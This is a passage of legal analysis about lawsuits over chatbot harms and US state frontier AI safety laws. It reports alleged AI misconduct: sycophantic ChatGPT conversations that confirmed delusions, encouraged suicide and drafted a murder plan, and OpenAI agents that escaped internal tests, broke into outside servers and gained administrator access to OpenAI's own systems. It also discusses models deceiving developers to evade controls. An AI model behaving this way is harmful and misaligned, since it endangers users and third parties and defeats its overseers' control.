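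*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, correctly predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits. It left open whether such early victories would give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough litigation to "extinguish the AI industry".

### Suicide and delusions

The Raines sued OpenAI three months after Conway's ruling. They blame features of GPT-4o, the model their son Adam used, including its memory of earlier conversations, its imitation of human sympathy and its tendency to agree with him. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nothing then stopped the conversations. If that is right, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that it had no way of noticing he was in danger.

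In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits in California on a single day. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, one of them aged 17. The other three were brought by people who say ChatGPT encouraged delusions they survived, including a Canadian man who became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The plaintiffs in all seven suits blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe, and allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release the model ahead of a Google product.

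OpenAI faced many similar claims in 2026. In June, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that missing safeguards had allowed ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

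The suit over Mathias Habib, filed in October, differs from most of these because his family describes no earlier vulnerability. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he was a healthy 15-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT, unprompted, persuaded him over three months of conversations that life was suffering. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI will presumably look for other causes. But the lack of earlier vulnerability matters legally because OpenAI would lose an argument it has used against the Raines. Two other plaintiffs whom the group helped to sue, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died.

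### Medical advice and violence

The medical suits allege harmful advice more than flattery. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued after her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The obvious alternative design is a chatbot that sends such users to a doctor. OpenAI can answer that many people can't easily reach a doctor, which is Ramakrishnan's point about the public value of medical answers.

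Three suits concern violence against other people. In December 2025 First County Bank sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft as executor for Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid beliefs for months, including that his mother was spying on him. It blames ChatGPT's sycophancy and memory, as the suicide suits do. Adams took no part in those conversations and had no way to protect herself from them.

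In the second, over the Florida State University shooting, the plaintiff goes further and alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A suit reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* in November 2026 combines both kinds of allegation. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

### Deepfakes

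Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over altered photographs. She argues that the company's chatbot, Grok, complied with users' requests because of how it was designed, and she also claims public nuisance, emotional distress and violation of a privacy statute. National Law Review notes that she does not sue or name the users who typed the requests. Leaving them out is practical because anonymous users are hard to find and usually cannot pay damages, but it allows xAI to argue that the real wrongdoers are missing from the case.

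### The states' suits

By the end of November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI. The eight that sued in October share lawyers, and their complaints have large passages of text in common. Bernard and Hendrix describe the accusations as similar to those the states made against Meta, which settled with them in August. Besides objecting to OpenAI's safety claims, the states argue that it designed its products to build dependency and collected children's data without proper consent. They also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Iowa adds a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

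A state's deception claim is easier to prove than the families' claims in one respect. The state generally has to show only that the company misled consumers, not that a chatbot caused any particular death.

Florida's suit is older and more aggressive. The state's attorney general sued Altman as well as OpenAI, after opening an investigation that later grew to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The state wants a court to declare Altman and ChatGPT a public nuisance, and OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). In September, a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

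Two weeks later, Florida asked the state court to restrict ChatGPT immediately. The state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other companies' servers and government websites, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The incidents support a claim that OpenAI can't control its agents, but they are weaker evidence for restricting a chatbot that teenagers use, because they involved agents that had escaped from internal tests.

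California's suit is about those agents. The state's attorney general alleges that they also attacked foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court can now order OpenAI to hand over documents that the investigators say they could not get.

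### Section 230

Developers' most familiar defense is Section 230, which social media companies also use. It bars courts from treating a provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that *another* person or company provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta.

A chatbot writes its own answers, so the statute seems a poor fit. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. OpenAI reportedly did plead it in its answer to the Raines. A developer could argue that a model only recombines what its training data and its users supplied. xAI's position is somewhat better than OpenAI's because other people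 provided both the photographs of St. Clair and the instructions to alter them. But the statute does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content. No appeals court appears to have decided how that applies to a chatbot.

Even social media companies, which host other people's posts, are now having trouble with the Section 230 defense. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, and that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms. OpenAI could not easily argue that ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine were third-party content.

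In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let about 2,400 suits against social media companies proceed without deciding whether Section 230 covers them (Stanciuc 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). It held that the statute provides a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in a post in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, objects that this destroys the statute's main benefit, ending bad cases before they become expensive.

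The difference is mostly about when a company can appeal. Suppose defending a suit through discovery and trial costs $5 million and settling it costs $1 million. A company that cannot appeal a judge's early refusal to dismiss may well settle, even if it would have won on appeal. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not control appeals in California's state courts, where most of the injury suits against OpenAI are.

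### Free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle for plaintiffs, because its protection does not depend on who wrote the words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the two arguments that Character Technologies made. The first was that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. A California appeals court did so in McCollum v. CBS (1988), in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's death. The second was that users have a right to receive speech, and that a court would violate this right by ordering changes to the chatbot.

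Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. Payne (2025), reporting for the Associated Press in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, writes that she rejected the defense "at least for now", so she could have returned to the question after seeing the evidence.

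The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had been too dismissive of the expressive nature of AI output and had misapplied an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed when an algorithm's choices express a human's views. A commentary from the think tank AEI warned that other courts could deter companies from developing generative AI by following Conway's ruling.

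FIRE has the stronger argument in saying that chatbot output is speech in some sense. People read it as language, and a law that banned chatbots from criticizing the president would raise a First Amendment problem. But this doesn't settle the injury suits, because the Constitution does not protect all speech from liability. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI will not concede any such intent, so it has a stronger speech defense in the Florida State case than the publisher had. In October 2026, the widow of one of the Florida State victims told the court that free speech can't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). There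 is no reported ruling yet.

Age checks and parental controls are easier to defend against a free-speech objection than a rule about what a chatbot may write. That may be one reason so many complaints focus on them.

### Causation and terms of use

Judges traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the chain of causation unless the defendant had custody of the victim or had caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's supreme court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. The Raines can answer that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging their son's suicide, not just of failing to prevent it.

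In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributes Adam's death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. The company says he had shown risk factors for years before he used the chatbot and that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, which do not show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

The number of users makes causation harder to prove. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which is 1.2 million people if it has about 800 million weekly users. Some of them would have died whether or not they had used a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have dissuaded others, who have no reason to appear in court. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence from the particular conversation that ChatGPT made a difference. No trial appears to have tested such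 evidence yet, since Conway only had to assume that Garcia's account was true.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18, banned using ChatGPT for self-harm and told users that they relied on it at their own risk. This seems the weakest of the main defenses. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and a company that knows many teenagers ignore its rules can hardly call their use unforeseeable. The California Supreme Court also held in City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court (2007) that a waiver cannot excuse gross negligence. And people can be harmed without ever accepting the terms, as Suzanne Adams was.

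Warnings can still help a developer when the injury depends on someone believing the output. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. xAI, by contrast, sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

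### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in a suit over a death or injury linked to a chatbot, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on one. The most important venue is San Francisco, home of the coordinated proceeding now titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law expects its October suits to join it. Coordination lets one judge decide common questions, such as whether GPT-4o is a product, and try a few representative cases first. The trial results would not bind the remaining families but would give both sides a much better idea of what a settlement should cost. The first trial has no publicly reported date.

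The state suits are spread more widely. Nine state courts, including Florida's, are set to hear many of the same claims in parallel, and California's suit is in a tenth court. OpenAI could win most of these cases and still have to change ChatGPT nationwide if one judge ordered a change that the company could not practically limit to one state.

### From individual users to mass harm

Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families, and the harm came through conversation, whereas the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be strangers to the developer. The cases about violence are therefore a better guide to how courts would treat a catastrophe than the suicide cases are, and the Florida State case may be the best one now pending. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn, developers will cite the ruling when a model helps someone plan a much larger attack.

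One precedent for such a duty is Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991, and even in California it may not help the victims of a mass attack, who are rarely identifiable in advance. A developer whose human reviewers read a flagged conversation is more like the therapist than a developer whose software never flagged it. A duty based on actual knowledge could therefore discourage monitoring unless courts also required reasonable monitoring.

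Rulings about speech will apply more readily to some cases than others. A developer whose model explained how to make a pathogen could argue that the model only conveyed information. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network is not expressing anything, so the First Amendment would be of little use to its developer. In another August 2026 case, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, gains access. Masnick points out in Techdirt's *negligence* archive that deciding which person is difficult. It could be the user when an outsider instructs the agent, but OpenAI's internal tests involved no outside user to blame.

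Courts may also hesitate to extend a duty as the number of victims grows. If ten million people sued over a power failure, a judge would have to consider whether any company could operate under such a duty, a concern that does not arise when compensating one family. California's courts have refused to recognize duties for that sort of reason. A victory for the Raines would therefore be weak evidence that the victims of a catastrophe could win.

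Public nuisance avoids part of this problem because a state can seek to remove a danger before it injures anyone else. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar theory in 2021, overturning a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, so a win in California would not guarantee one elsewhere. If California's courts accept that testing dangerous agents without adequate containment is a public nuisance, a judge could order better containment after a near miss, for which negligence law offers no remedy.

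## State frontier safety laws and how they feed into lawsuits

A court order to improve containment binds only the company in the case. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed an enforceable duty of care on all the largest developers in advance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since then mostly require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. These laws give victims no new claim for damages, but the resulting documents may help victims win ordinary negligence cases.

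### What SB 1047 would have done

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, and to some expensively modified versions of them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

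Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for much beyond training and testing.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* pointed out that the state's Civil Code already required Californians to use ordinary care toward one another. The bill's main change was to enforcement. It would have let the state's attorney general sue before any accident and ask a court to stop a release. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a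 model that took $1 billion of computing, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. Courts could also have awarded compensatory and punitive damages.

Some provisions addressed known weaknesses of tort liability. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable, which would have helped victims prove causation. They would have been barred from using contracts to shift liability to customers. If a developer had structured its corporate group to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could have made its affiliates pay, much as Shavell suggested for judgment-proof companies.

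OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed California's SB 1047, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation, and that focusing on large models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

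Newsom was right that a model's size is a crude guide to its danger, but SB 53, which he signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same computing threshold. SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of care, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its large penalties, which suggests that these were the more serious obstacles to his signing the earlier bill.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The final version of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, to try again. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report's findings.

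The working group also recommended assessments by outsiders, so that summer's version of SB 53 required annual audits. These would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. By September, legislators had dropped the audits, one of many changes they made to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, while several trade groups still opposed it or wanted further amendments.

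Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its legislative findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which loosely recalls SB 1047. This statement is in the preamble, so it creates no duty, but a plaintiff could quote it.

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of this ban perhaps the most significant change that Governor Kathy Hochul obtained. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3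 million instead of $30 million. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. But Illinois legislators restored the independent audit requirement that California's had removed, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

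### The three laws compared

The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois statute. A "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Same thresholds as California |
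| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same, with a description "in detail" | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
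| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a financial services office handles missing or false filings | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles missing or false filings |
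| Private suits over safety duties | The act provides for none | The act expressly creates none | The act expressly creates none |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Small differences in wording may matter in court. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. New York requires it to describe in detail how the developer "handles" them, which leaves less room for generalities. New York's financial services department can also consider further reporting requirements without new legislation.

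A developer may be able to meet duties under a state frontier safety law by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. In California and New York, this option covers incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires audits. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard violates state law. A state attorney general could therefore enforce federal guidance that is voluntary under federal law.

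### How large the penalties are

The state enforces the safety duties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A tort judgment could be far larger. At the $5 million per death that Weil used, an accident that killed 51 people, just enough to pass the threshold for catastrophe, would result in $255 million in damages.

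The penalties can do little by themselves. If a developer promised in its framework to take the precaution from the earlier example, which costs $40 million a year, and then skipped it, the penalty for a single first violation would be at most $1 million. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a model that took $1 billion of computing could have reached $100 million, but only if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat.

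The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A court would probably not count each day without the precaution as a separate violation, because legislators in New York and Illinois wrote an explicit daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement but none for breaking a framework. If a court did count each day, a year without the precaution could cost a developer $1.09 billion in either state.

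The penalty provisions do not authorize courts to block a release. For a large developer, the financial risk therefore comes mostly from how a breach might affect a private lawsuit.

### A violation as evidence of negligence

The weight of a statutory violation in a negligence suit varies by state. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. New York's courts treat the violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is evidence of negligence, which the defendant can answer with evidence that it was careful.

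Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people must approve any copying of an unreleased model's weights, but lets the practice lapse. An employee steals the weights and sells them to a terrorist, who uses the model's expert help to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. All three statutes require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the lapse is a violation (in Illinois, from 2028). The lapse contributed to the theft, and help with chemical weapons is one of the dangers named in the statutes. The victims' families could therefore argue strongly that the developer was negligent. Their argument would be much weaker if the developer's only violation were publishing a transparency report late, because late publication seldom causes injuries.

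The definition of catastrophic risk rules out many other plaintiffs. The Raines could not use these statutes, since a suicide after conversations with a chatbot is not one of the listed dangers. Information that a user could find elsewhere in a similar form does not count either. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so the statutes would probably not cover an attack in which a gang directed the model at every step. By contrast, SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack.

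The families of three people killed by a nerve agent would be in a less certain position. A court could reasonably let them rely on the violation, because the statutes define a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, not an actual number of casualties, and the developer neglected a precaution meant to reduce that risk.

A developer could also argue that these are disclosure laws and do not set a standard of care. The argument has some force, because the legislatures let each company decide what to promise, and a court may hesitate to treat violating a company's own framework like violating a speed limit. A plaintiff could answer that the legislatures penalized failure to follow a framework separately from failure to publish one, which would make little sense if they cared only about disclosure.

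New York and Illinois legislators also wrote that their acts create no private right of action. Judges disagree about whether a plaintiff can use such a statute to prove negligence, and some see this as a way around the legislature's decision not to create that right. Plaintiffs can credibly reply that the legislature in all three states preserved rights and remedies under existing law, and that a negligence claim existed before the statute did. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) provides that a large developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible, though it could have argued this without the provision.

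California's SB 53 has no clause denying a private right of action. Only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, but a private claim may still be possible under the state's unfair competition law, which lets people who lost money through an unlawful business practice seek restitution and an injunction. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), California's supreme court allowed such a claim over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the statute's private right to sue. A business that bought access to a model because of a false statement about its developer's framework might therefore sue. It could not recover damages for an injury this way, and SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

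### Frameworks as a measure of reasonable care

A framework can help a plaintiff even when nobody has violated a statute, because it shows which precautions the developer considered feasible. An expert witness can compare it with rivals' frameworks, which show what they considered feasible, because every large developer has to address the same ten subjects. SB 1047 would have made a comparison with developers of similarly powerful models expressly relevant to whether a company had taken reasonable care. The enacted laws leave the relevance of such comparisons to the ordinary rules of evidence.

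Those rules differ between states. In Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles (1968), which involved a collision with a police car, California's supreme court held that an organization's own safety rules are evidence of what reasonable care requires. New York's courts are less favorable to plaintiffs. In Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera (2005), a woman was hurt when another operagoer fell on her while returning to his seat in the dark. She relied on the opera's guidelines for its ushers, but the state's highest court refused to base liability on internal rules that go beyond ordinary care.

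A New York developer whose framework promised more than its competitors' would cite that case. But the opera was free to ignore its guidelines, while a large developer is legally bound to follow its framework. It is hard to predict which of these facts a New York judge would find more important.

Revisions to a developer's framework may be more damaging in court than the framework itself. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company drops a promise to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, explains that the tests were delaying releases, and has an accident six months later. A jury would hear the company's own explanation for weakening its precautions. The Raines are making a comparable argument about ChatGPT's earlier refusal to discuss suicide, but they had to reconstruct the change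 themselves.

A transparency report can also weaken a developer's defense that a misuse was unforeseeable. In that report, which is due by the time a new frontier model is released, a large developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

Developers' lawyers have a reason to prefer vague frameworks. A specific promise such as "We will isolate every dangerous test from the internet" creates a possible violation and gives a jury a standard to apply, so they may prefer wording like "we consider appropriate containment." According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a cautiously worded framework may well comply. But a developer that promised almost nothing cannot impress a jury by showing that it kept its promises.

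### Incident reports, audits and discovery

The public will see little of what developers report to the states. California, New York and Illinois all exempted critical incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A yearly total would not help a victim in the position of Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it. But the state agencies can pass incident reports to attorneys general, who can then investigate.

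An exemption from public records laws does not ordinarily protect documents from discovery. An agency might resist a subpoena by claiming that it received a report in confidence, but a plaintiff who has already sued can request the developer's own copy. Congress has gone further for some industries, for example by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages so that investigators can write freely. None of the three frontier laws has a similar rule.

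Routine reports may be the most useful documents for plaintiffs. Every three months, a large developer normally has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. After an accident, a plaintiff could ask for two years of these summaries to see when the company first described the danger. The company would have difficulty withholding them as work its lawyers had prepared for litigation. In a 2020 case over a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report that its law firm had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The same reasoning applies to a document that a statute requires.

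However, many incidents will not trigger a mandatory report. Theft of weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if a catastrophe happens, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in this way. SB 1047's wider definition included a model's autonomous behavior that nobody had requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general.

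Illinois's audits will examine a company more closely. From 2028, a developer must give an auditor with no financial interest in it access to all reasonably necessary materials. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the statute's requirements, the reason for it, and the quality of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and explain the nature of its redactions. Even if a judge kept the report from the jury, a plaintiff's lawyers could use it to work out which failures to ask about and which auditors to question. The developer must also keep the unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

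Developers may require auditors to work on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking or copying, so a subpoena to an auditor could produce very little. Developers may also redact trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public. A court can order disclosure of secrets to the opposing lawyers alone, but those lawyers may not learn enough from the public version to know what to request.

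An audit can also help a developer. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the statute, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework, and does not certify that a model is safe. A jury might not appreciate the difference. If the audit found no violations, a plaintiff would have to argue that the framework was too weak, which is more complicated than showing that the developer broke it.

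Employees may provide better leads than any of these documents. In California, a covered employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation, and the court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois legislators amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already lets employees sue, to cover good-faith reports about violations of the new law. A complaint under either law is usually public and may describe safety failures that no victim has heard of.

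The Illinois General Assembly exempted covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from the state's freedom of information law, but this is a drafting error, because the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Someone seeking such a report could argue that the exemption does not apply, although a court might well treat the number as an obvious mistake.

### Enforcement so far

Only SB 53 was in force during 2026, and by early December no attorney general appeared to have sued for penalties under it. California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on unfair competition and public nuisance claims instead. That choice makes sense because SB 53 does not penalize careless testing as such, and its penalty section does not provide for the court order the state wants.

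In the best-known compliance dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said that it had complied, arguing that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

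The dispute shows how much a developer can gain from writing its own rules. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project's reading. The California Legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally, but that instruction does not clearly extend to the private document that the statute makes binding. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to take a written position on such questions every year.

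## State bills that widen or limit developers' liability

The frontier safety laws may give juries more evidence about a developer's precautions, but they barely alter the rules of a tort suit. Other state bills would change which defenses a developer can raise, who can sue it, whether it is liable without fault, and which companies get protection. California has enacted two modest measures that help plaintiffs. Bills that would impose strict liability or shield developers from suits have had much less success.

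### Barred defenses and new rights to sue

AB 316, a 2025 California bill, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers a hospital that runs a model as well as the company that trained the model.

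The law probably changes little in practice. Defendants can sometimes escape liability by showing that another person's free choice caused the harm, but a model is not a legal person, so many judges would have rejected this argument anyway. Plaintiffs must also still prove every element of their claims, such as knowledge, which LASST must show in its suit over the Hugging Face intrusion.

SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, gives people a new right to sue the operators of companion chatbots, defined as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order, attorney's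 fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The fixed sum helps people whose losses are hard to measure. An operator that never sent the reminders to 100,000 minors would owe at least $100 million if each minor could show an injury from one violation. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But it would be difficult to show that a missing reminder caused an injury. OpenAI might also argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or research, but many people use ChatGPT for companionship.

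Other legislators have considered similar rights to sue. A Michigan bill would let minors and their guardians sue over chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, and seek punitive damages, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that an early version of Illinois's frontier safety act would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

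### Strict liability bills in Rhode Island and New York

Rhode Island legislators have gone further than California's by proposing strict liability. In 2025 Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced bills to make developers pay for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI system. Gu said the legislation was narrowly about accidents in which a system did something harmful that its user did not intend, according to What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site.

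That scope leaves out most of the pending chatbot suits, including those over the deaths of Adam Raine, who was a user, and Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her deliberately. The bills better fit an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion.

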